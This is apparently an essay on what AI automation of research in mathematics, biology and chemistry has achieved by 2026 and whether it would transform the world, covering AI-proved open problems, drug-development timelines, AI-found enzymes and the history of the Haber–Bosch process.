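FrontierMath tests whether AI can find answers that somebody already knows. Solving a problem that nobody has solved is much harder. Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of Astra, with a fixed budget, on a set of open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports that Google DeepMind tested its AlphaProof Nexus on a larger set. OpenAI later gave thousands of open problems to a stronger, unreleased model, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives the totals.

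| Problems | AI system | Solved, by the company's or tester's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 43 with known answers (FrontierMath Tier 4) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| 68 open Erdős problems | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | 2 (3%) |
| 353 open Erdős problems | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (under 3%) |
| About 4,000 open problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | At least 372 (9%) |

The last three rows don't measure progress from one system to the next, because the problems and budgets differed. A success rate of nine per cent is low, but human experts had left these problems unsolved, some of them for decades. AI can also make up for a low rate by trying thousands of problems. OpenAI's average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

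A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had actually found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

### From Erdős to Navier–Stokes

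Sounder results came in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In July, Anthropic's Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question in algebra, and others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

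In August, OpenAI published results on ten problems, all with complete Lean proofs. Scientific American reported that experts then found two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. Lean can't detect missing credit because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

The most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex then shrinks and spins ever faster, while its energy stays finite. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.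 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

Mathematicians think the proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). It also appears to qualify for the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize, because the official wording allows an external force. But Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts cared about fluids that blow up without one. Three mathematicians have since posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. The method needs a highly contrived force, unlike anything in nature.

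The 88 hours don't reflect everything people contributed to this result. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after another group had solved a related one. They also arranged for each group to receive the others' best ideas. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already described how to build a force that triggers a blow-up. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were working on the problem and alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies the allegation.

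### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. One contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger statement that it has none with a real part above 1/2. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can't efficiently solve even approximately. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that none of these claims had been confirmed at the time of the release.

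A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The withdrawals are a tiny share of the 722 manuscripts, but one day is not long enough to find most of the errors.

At release, 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, had Lean proofs. The repository has since put the share at about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the majority that have no Lean proof.

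The manuscripts vary widely in quality, and so do experts' opinions of them. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counted dozens of remarkable results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found only seven relevant, and only one had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

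OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from one agent responding to one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. The proofs can be correct even if his caution is justified, but the claim matters for automation because people would have very little of the proving left to do if a single prompt were enough.

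### What people still do

By the end of 2026, AI could do much of the proving in mathematics, the part of the job most people associate with mathematicians, but it had not taken over the whole field.

Mathematical research includes choosing which problems to work on. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, but several mathematicians suspect that the model also posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. Human judgment can also misdirect research. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people made little progress on Erdős's conjecture about distances partly because they believed it was true, so few looked for a counterexample.

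Building theories is harder to automate or even to test. A good theory, such as calculus, supplies concepts that later mathematicians can use on problems its inventors never imagined. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, described the model behind the May proof as executing "like an amazing mathematician" without inventing something fundamentally new. A few of the October manuscripts may contain deeper ideas, but finding them will take experts years.

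Experts also judge which results matter. The Navier–Stokes proof answered the question as the Clay Institute wrote it, but fluid dynamicists had to explain why another version was more important.

Reading the output may now be the slowest part. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is 166 pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. If two experts each spent two weeks on every October manuscript, the whole batch would take about 60 years of their combined working time. The model solved the 372 problems with the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

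Whether this delay slows mathematics down depends on what mathematics is for. If the aim is to know which statements are true, AI can build new proofs on old ones that no person has read, as long as Lean accepts them all. But many mathematicians want to understand why a statement is true. A group of winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, warned in an open letter that AI companies risk closing lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians recommended using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with experts guiding the libraries of checked results.

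### How mathematics changes other things

If AI took over all of this work too, mathematics could advance enormously, but the wider effects would depend on spillovers into other fields.

Mathematics could change the world most directly through better algorithms. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with *n* rows, takes about *n*³ steps by the usual method. One October manuscript claims a method whose steps grow only as *n*^2.25, compared with a previous record of about *n*^2.37. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says such multiplication makes up most of the world's computing, so a practical improvement would be very valuable. But nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

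The exponent describes how the number of steps grows as tables get very large, and it does not include any constant multiplier. If the new method needed a billion times *n*^2.25 steps (an invented figure), it would beat the usual method only for tables with more than a trillion rows, which are too large for any computer to store.

The effects could reach cryptography sooner. Online banking and private messaging rely on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in any reasonable time. A fast solution to one of them could do serious damage as soon as somebody ran it, and a government that kept it secret could read other countries' messages. According to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), there is no evidence that AI has come close to breaking the main systems. However, in the summer of 2026 Anthropic used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses, spending $100,000 on computation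 (Willison, 2026).

Physics and engineering need more than a list of true statements. Engineers design aircraft with the Navier–Stokes equations and didn't need a proof about whether solutions blow up to do so. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and lift, but OpenAI's proof hasn't supplied that insight so far. Other results replace methods that already work. The new Riemann result would let computers find certain square roots in number theory quickly without making random choices, Mowshowitz writes, but methods that use random choices already work well.

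Mathematics can take decades to find a practical use, as it did with the CT scanner. In 1917, the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along straight lines through it. A CT scanner does this with X-rays, and doctors first scanned a patient in 1971, 54 years later. The physicist Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for his part in the invention, worked out the mathematics himself without knowing about Radon's paper. The scanner also needed electronic computers and good X-ray detectors, so it probably wouldn't have arrived any sooner if Radon had proved his theorem ten years earlier. AI could shorten such delays by finding old theorems that fit new problems, as GPT-5 did with the papers on Erdős's problems, but finding Radon's theorem wouldn't have supplied the computers and detectors.

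Mathematics could also improve AI itself, since faster matrix multiplication would strengthen the software loop. Proving theorems also requires a model to notice and correct its own errors, because a single mistake can ruin a long proof. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck thinks this ability will carry over to fields such as biology and materials science, because OpenAI's training methods aren't specific to mathematics. If he is right, proving theorems would matter mainly as practice for other sciences, where AI would have larger effects.

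### Little effect, or too early to tell?

Mowshowitz quotes two economists who were as impressed as the mathematicians. Joshua Gans called 6 October probably the biggest day of scientific advancement in history. Kevin Bryan thought it should have been front-page news around the world. But he said that if he ran strategy at an AI company, his first priority would be to do the same for medicine, cancer and batteries as fast as possible.

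Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links implies that even infinitely productive mathematicians would barely raise GDP, because the economy spends so little on mathematics. But the formula leaves out the spillovers that make mathematics useful. Jordana Cepelewicz, an editor at *Quanta Magazine*, says mathematicians choose problems less for their practical answers than for the ideas people find while solving them. If so, an AI that goes straight to the answer may produce less useful mathematics than people did, even when every proof is correct.

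The record of 2026 supports the conclusion that the effects of automation in mathematics have not had time to appear, but not the stronger conclusion that a field can be almost fully automated with little effect on the world. AI had automated much of the proving, but not the whole field, and the largest batch of results was only weeks old when people began asking what it had changed. By comparison, 54 years passed between Radon's theorem and the first CT scan of a patient.

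A rapid transformation through mathematics alone looks unlikely, since even hundreds of solved problems brought no immediate practical breakthrough. Algorithms and cryptography would be the best places to look for early effects, because new methods there can spread as software, without factories or clinical trials. If AI kept solving problems at this rate until 2030 and programmers still had no faster methods to use, that would greatly strengthen the case that a field can be automated with little effect outside it.

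## Biology and medicine

Biology is harder to automate than mathematics because a computer can check a proof, while biologists usually have to wait for cells to grow to test an idea. But discoveries in biology matter to anyone who falls ill. The best-known forecast for the field is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

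### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to do. He insists that it would be a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would plan experiments, invent new methods and direct the work much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

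His argument depends on a small number of very important discoveries. He thinks biologists make about one a year and that together these arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are ways to measure living things or change them precisely, such as gene sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR.

Amodei believes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend more on talent than on money or luck. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many began as small projects that nobody thought promising. Some also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

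A tenfold rate of discovery gives Amodei's forecast only if the rest of biology speeds up as much. He thinks it mostly would, because he expects everything else to follow from the big discoveries. If those discoveries drive half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of his range. If each advance instead needs a discovery followed by slow work that used to take as long as the discovery did, the speed-up is only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

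He also lists several things that extra intelligence can't easily replace:

- Experiments take time. Work on cells can take days or weeks, animal studies take months, and long-term studies of people take decades. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Good data are scarce. Biologists have huge quantities of measurements, but few that isolate one cause from thousands of others.
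- Living things are complicated. The chemistry of the body is so entangled that it is hard to change one part in a predictable way.
- People have rights and laws. Trials need approval and willing patients, and an AI that shared human values wouldn't try to get round either.

These limits make Amodei very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, since too much would have to go right the first time. Over a longer period, he expects AI to find ways around some of them, for example by developing cell models good enough to replace animal experiments. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because so many projects could run at the same time.

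### Reasons to expect less

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical and that computation can't remove them. Almost every experiment in molecular biology involves copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. If each experiment depends on the last, a laboratory can run only about 50 a year, even with a million virtual biologists to interpret the results. Human cells divide only about once a day. Making the DNA for a single human protein costs several hundred dollars, and the price of DNA hasn't fallen since 2020.

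One way to avoid slow lab experiments would be a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough for biologists to experiment on a computer. But no one can yet reliably predict whether a gene from a small plant will even work in the bacterium *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, and hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes have unknown functions. McCarty thinks scientists will need better measuring tools and many more real experiments before they can build a virtual cell, so AI might be most useful after scientists have done the slow work it is supposed to replace.

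He also quotes a laboratory head whose team spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. A robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. (Robotic laboratories have advanced further in chemistry, where the steps are more uniform.)

The history of drug research gives another reason for doubt. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same decades, many steps in the research became far cheaper or faster. DNA sequencing, for example, sped up more than a billionfold. Amodei can answer that these were only tools and that people still made the decisions. But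 the record shows that a huge gain in one part of the research can fail to improve the output of medicines.

CRISPR is also a weaker example than it first seems. Researchers spent part of those 25 years doing necessary experiments. They reported the odd repeats in 1987, noticed in 2005 that pieces of virus DNA sat between them, and confirmed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria. In 2012 they showed that they could direct its cutting enzyme to a chosen piece of DNA. A cleverer scientist might have avoided some of the delays between these steps, but would still have needed to do some of the experiments. Regulators did not approve the first CRISPR medicine until late 2023.

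The virtual biologist Amodei describes also outperforms the best people at engineering and programming, and could design its own instruments. Many of the discoveries on his list, such as better microscopes, came partly from physics and chemistry. An AI scientist that could do only biology might wait years for somebody else to build a better microscope, so it would probably fall well short of his forecast.

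### From an idea to a patient

Most of the benefits Amodei expects would have to reach people as treatments. A new drug usually starts with a target, often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it and test it in animals. Phase I trials then test its safety in a small group of people. Phase II trials test for signs that it works, usually in a few hundred patients at most, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands.

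The figures below for the stages before Phase I come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010). Those from Phase I onwards come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a study by the American trade group Biotechnology Innovation Organization and two partners.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
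| Animal and other laboratory safety tests | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I trials | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II trials | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Developing a drug, from target to approved medicine, takes about 16 years. Only 8 per cent of drugs that enter Phase I are approved, and less than 3 per cent of projects that begin with a target produce a medicine.

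If AI made the search for a molecule instant but changed nothing else, a successful drug would still take 11.5 years, so the process would be only 1.4 times as fast. A higher success rate would reduce the number of failures before a success, but it wouldn't shorten those 11.5 years. Having fewer failures matters most when scientists have to learn from each one before they can try something better.

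There is a little evidence that AI improves a drug's odds of success in clinical trials. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 21 successes among 24 drugs that had finished Phase I, and 4 among 10 that had finished Phase II. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI helps in Phase II, because the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, and the usual rate is 29 per cent.

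The last column of the next table covers a hypothetical disease for which researchers test each new drug only after the previous one has failed. The final row shows what would happen if AI understood disease well enough for 80 per cent of drugs to pass each phase.

| What AI changes | From idea to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | Average wait for a success, one drug at a time |
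| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16 years | 8 | 131 years |
| Instant discovery | 11.5 years | 8 | 73 years |
| Instant discovery, with Jayatunga and colleagues' success rates in Phases I and II | 11.5 years | 18 | 43 years |
| Instant discovery, with 80% success in every phase | 11.5 years | 46 | 19 years |

Companies test many drugs at once, so the actual wait for a treatment is shorter than 131 years. But the comparison shows why better predictions could help more than faster chemistry. In the last row, fewer failures shorten the wait by a further 54 years, nearly as much as instant discovery did, even though each trial takes just as long.

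Amodei thinks trials would become shorter too. Much of their slowness, he argues, comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. A standard rule of thumb supports him. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's benefit, a simple trial needs roughly

patients in each group = 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the size of the benefit relative to the natural variation between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, and a strong one with a *d* of 0.8 needs only 25. He points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and suggests that excellent treatments might take about a year from start to finish. A few attempts at a year each would fit easily into his five to ten years.

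But the vaccines had unusual advantages. The disease was spreading so fast that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could collect enough cases within months, and governments paid for production before they knew the results. Even when a drug has a strong benefit, researchers need about 3,000 people to take it without suffering a particular side effect before they can be reasonably sure that the side effect strikes fewer than one person in 1,000. And a one-year trial can't directly show that a pill taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75. For ageing, Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological marker that would show early on whether a treatment works.

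### AlphaFold

The best-known success of AI in biology automated one task, finding the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain, often about as accurately as a laboratory could measure it. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

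AlphaFold also depended on earlier laboratory work. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had collected over five decades and stored in a common format. Few other problems in biology have data that good.

AlphaFold 2's effects so far are real but modest compared with the achievement. According to an Innovation Growth Lab analysis that Google DeepMind cites, researchers who use it submit over 40 per cent more new experimental protein structures. But they may have been more productive anyway, which is hard to correct for completely. The number of new medicines has not visibly jumped. The US regulator approved 53 in 2020 and 50 in 2024. However, a typical project that began when AlphaFold's predictions came out in 2021 wouldn't deliver a drug until about 2037, so we can't yet learn much from approvals.

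Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that his company was trying to build AI into scientists' daily work across the whole research process, a different aim from AlphaFold's. Anthropic's aim is closer to what an AI scientist would have to do.

### Agents that propose and design

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates and refines hypotheses. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language. Some agents then search the literature and propose explanations, while others criticise them. In a tournament, agents debate the proposals two at a time, and the system combines and rewrites the best ones before the next round.

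In the most striking test, researchers at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species. They had worked on the problem for about a decade and had not yet published their answer, which was that the DNA takes tails from different viruses. Within two days, the co-scientist ranked the same answer first. However, New Scientist reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group that described how this DNA takes virus tails, so it had less left to work out than the comparison of two days with ten years suggests. The researchers' decade of work also included the experiments that confirmed the answer, which the co-scientist did not do. In a separate test, several drugs that it suggested for a form of leukaemia slowed the growth of cancer cells in laboratory dishes, but much more testing would be needed to show that they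 help patients.

pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Anthropic's Claude Science designed successful binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets. In many cases it improved on the results of design competitions for the same targets. When it worked on all 15 in one session, 26.7 per cent of its designs stuck with Mythos Preview and 22.6 per cent with Opus 4.8. Outside companies tested the designs in their laboratories, so this is better evidence than a benchmark score. But sticking to a target is an early requirement for a drug, and the exercise falls entirely within the 4.5 years at the start of the pipeline.

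### Drugs in trials

Which AI-designed drug has advanced furthest depends on how much of the design AI must have done for a drug to count. Under a loose definition, a strong candidate is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger found the molecule using physics simulations and machine learning, and its new owner, Takeda, reported success in Phase III trials in December 2025. But biologists had already identified the drug's target, and several companies were working on it.

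Rentosertib is a purer example because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company says it went from target to a molecule ready for safety testing in 18 months, compared with the usual 4.5 years.

In a Phase IIa trial in China, published in 2025, doctors gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging because the disease normally reduces that volume. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Neither drug moved through human trials unusually quickly, and that is the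 stage where we would expect delays, given the arithmetic of the pipeline.

### The enzyme and the Copenhagen group

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system autonomously, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The scientists had asked for interesting, undescribed examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists already use widely as tools.

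Researchers usually search very large genetic databases with a program that sorts sequences by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own account of the work, that such a program misses any unusual feature that isn't on its list. A person would notice more, but can't read billions of entries. The team's agents surveyed 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins and looked directly at the DNA around promising ones.

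*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a search in which about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted them, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The repeats sit beside two genes, one for the reverse transcriptase and one for a protein whose function is unknown. Anthropic named the system ART. The enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery is the arrangement around it.

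People did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments indicate that the virus copies the repeats into a series of distinct short RNAs, so scientists might be able to program ART as they program CRISPR. But ART's function remains unknown, and other scientists had not reviewed the paper when Anthropic released it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, who found the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating. It also reports that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Amodei called the finding preliminary, though he told the UN Security Council that it might turn out to be a new way of editing genes.

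Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its own. The Irish Times carried the New York Times report of his claims as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre says that he first saw the enzymes in 2022 and that his group found the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that the group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic credits its AI with finding. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

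Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on users' conversations and says its biology team has no access to them. It also says it knows of no earlier publication that describes ART. Both accounts could be true, since two groups can find the same thing in public data, and Mestre hadn't published. Outsiders can't check the training data, so they can't rule out his suspicion. Somebody could test that suspicion by giving the same task to an Anthropic model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts.

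Even if Claude found the system without help, the 21 hours don't replace Mestre's four years. The agents did a search that would take an expert weeks or months, but they didn't find out what ART does. CRISPR research was at a similar stage in 1987, when researchers had seen the repeats but didn't know what they were for. If AI could help biologists get from that stage to a working gene editor in two or three years instead of 25, that would support Amodei's forecast much more strongly than this discovery does.

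### What longer lives would be worth

If Amodei is right, the results of speeding up biology with AI will include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, at least 95 per cent less cancer and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He remarks on how different the world would be even if AI sped up only biology, and he clearly regards that world as transformed.

Estimates of what people would pay for longer lives support him. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) uses the value people place on better health and a lower risk of death to estimate what slower ageing would be worth to Americans. It puts the value at $38 trillion for one extra year of life expectancy and $367 trillion for ten. The $367 trillion is a lump sum that covers benefits far into the future. At interest rates of 2 to 3 per cent, it is equivalent to receiving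 between $7 trillion and $11 trillion every year, or between a third and a half of America's 2021 output of about $23 trillion.

Very little of that would appear in GDP, because nobody sells the extra years. A cure could even reduce GDP for a while, since a healthy person doesn't pay for hospital care. *Disease and Development* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2007) studied the large gains in life expectancy that followed new drugs and public health campaigns in the mid-20th century. Populations grew, but the paper found no evidence that income per person did. Other economists dispute the result. Those gains also came mostly from fewer children dying, whereas slower ageing would keep adults fit for work.

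The effect of longer lives on pension systems depends on when people retire. Somebody who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80 works for 56 per cent of their life. If they lived to 150 and still retired at 65, the share would drop to 30 per cent, and pension systems would be in serious trouble. If they retired at 120, it would rise to 67 per cent. Amodei expects a much higher ratio of workers to pensioners, which implies that most people would work several decades longer, by choice or necessity.

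There is therefore a good case that biology alone could transform the world if the standard is welfare, but only a weak case if it is economic growth. A lifespan of 150 would be about 75 years longer than Amodei's figure for today, a gain roughly twice the rise since industrialisation on Muehlhauser's charts. But better medicine would do much less for Muehlhauser's other measures, such as energy use, democracy or extreme poverty. Slower ageing would still be a much larger change than the universal cure for cancer that he considered, because it would delay most of the diseases of old age and keep people healthy for decades longer.

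## Chemistry and materials

Under the 2016 definition, AI scientists could transform the world by developing a single technology that drives the transition. Chemistry offers the best historical test of how much one technology can do. Before the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber and the engineer Carl Bosch found a way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, the starting point for most modern fertiliser. Roughly half of humanity now depends on this ammonia for food, but reaching that scale took most of a century, and research was only a small part of the process.

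### The Haber–Bosch process

Crops need nitrogen to make protein. Most of the air is nitrogen, but plants can't use it as a gas. The Haber–Bosch process combines it with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure pushes the reaction towards ammonia. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed, makes it fast enough to be useful.

Haber filed his patent in October 1908 (Erisman, 2008, *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*). On 2 July 1909 he showed the chemical company BASF an apparatus that made liquid ammonia continuously for about five hours. Commercial production began four years and two months later, on 9 September 1913, according to Smil's (1999) essay in *Nature*.

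BASF needed much more than chemistry in those four years. The process ran at over 100 atmospheres, which horrified the head of the company's laboratories because a vessel at only seven atmospheres had just exploded. Bosch was confident the steel industry could supply strong enough equipment. He also needed cheaper hydrogen and nitrogen, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*. Haber's catalyst contained osmium, one of the rarest metals, so BASF's chemists tested thousands of alternatives and settled on a form of iron. In *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), Bosch recalled that these problems had occupied hundreds of scientists. An AI scientist might have found the iron catalyst much sooner, but it would still have needed BASF's money and good steel.

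The first big effect was on war. When a blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, the process supplied the ammonia for its explosives, and Erisman thinks this may have prevented a quick Allied victory.

The effect on food came much later. In 1950, fewer than half of American maize fields received any inorganic nitrogen, and such fertiliser provided less than 2 per cent of the nitrogen in Chinese farming. By the late 1990s the figures were above 99 per cent and 75 per cent, according to Smil's *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture* (1999). The Depression and the Second World War had held the industry back. Farmers also needed new crop varieties, since traditional wheat tends to grow too tall and fall over when heavily fertilised. Norman Borlaug, who helped to develop shorter varieties, said they had ignited the Green Revolution and that fertiliser was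 its fuel.

Haber's demonstration came 41 years before 1950, and turning it into an industrial process took only four of those years. If an AI scientist had done that step instantly and nothing else had changed, the whole period would have been about a tenth shorter.

Smil estimates how many people the process feeds from its share of the world's protein supply. In the mid-1990s, about 85 per cent of the nitrogen in the world's food protein came from cropland, and synthetic fertiliser provided about half of the nitrogen in the crops, so roughly 40 per cent of the protein supply depended on it. Erisman estimates that 44 per cent of people depended on the fertiliser in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* gives a figure of 3.8 billion people, or half the world.

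These figures are uncertain because machinery and plant breeding improved over the same decades. Erisman had to assume how much yields would have risen without the extra nitrogen. People could also manage with less fertiliser if they ate less meat. But Smil calculates that even if everyone shared food equally and ate frugally, synthetic ammonia would have to supply at least a third of the nitrogen in the world's crops.

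It is still doubtful whether ammonia would pass Karnofsky's science test. It made a much larger population possible, but it looks more like a late part of the industrial revolution than a separate transition, because it relied on the coal, steel and engineering firms that industrialisation had already produced. Its history supports the idea that one chemical discovery can affect billions of people, but offers much less support for the idea that it can do so quickly or without help from other fields.

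### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory is a set of robots and instruments controlled by software that chooses each experiment based on the results so far. An early example is Adam, a "robot scientist" that Ross King and colleagues described in 2009. Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes but not which genes encode them. Adam used a model of yeast's chemistry to guess the genes, grew strains that lacked them and measured how the growth changed. King's team confirmed its conclusions by hand. Adam was an advance, but it could answer only one kind of question with one kind of experiment.

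The best-known example in materials science is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It makes inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. **Choose a target.** The targets come from databases of computed materials. A-Lab takes those that should be stable, or nearly so, and that shouldn't react with the air.
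2. **Write a recipe.** A model trained on published recipes looks for similar known materials and proposes up to five sets of ingredients. Another model picks the temperature.
3. **Make it.** Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and grind up the product.
4. **Measure it.** An instrument fires X-rays at the powder. Crystals scatter them in characteristic patterns, from which two more models estimate what the sample contains.
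5. **Choose again.** If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the software works out which ingredients reacted with each other and proposes a different route.

The last step takes into account that ingredients often form an intermediate compound first, and that the reaction tends to stall if turning this compound into the target releases little energy. For one target, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the software found a route whose final reaction released nearly ten times as much energy as before, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

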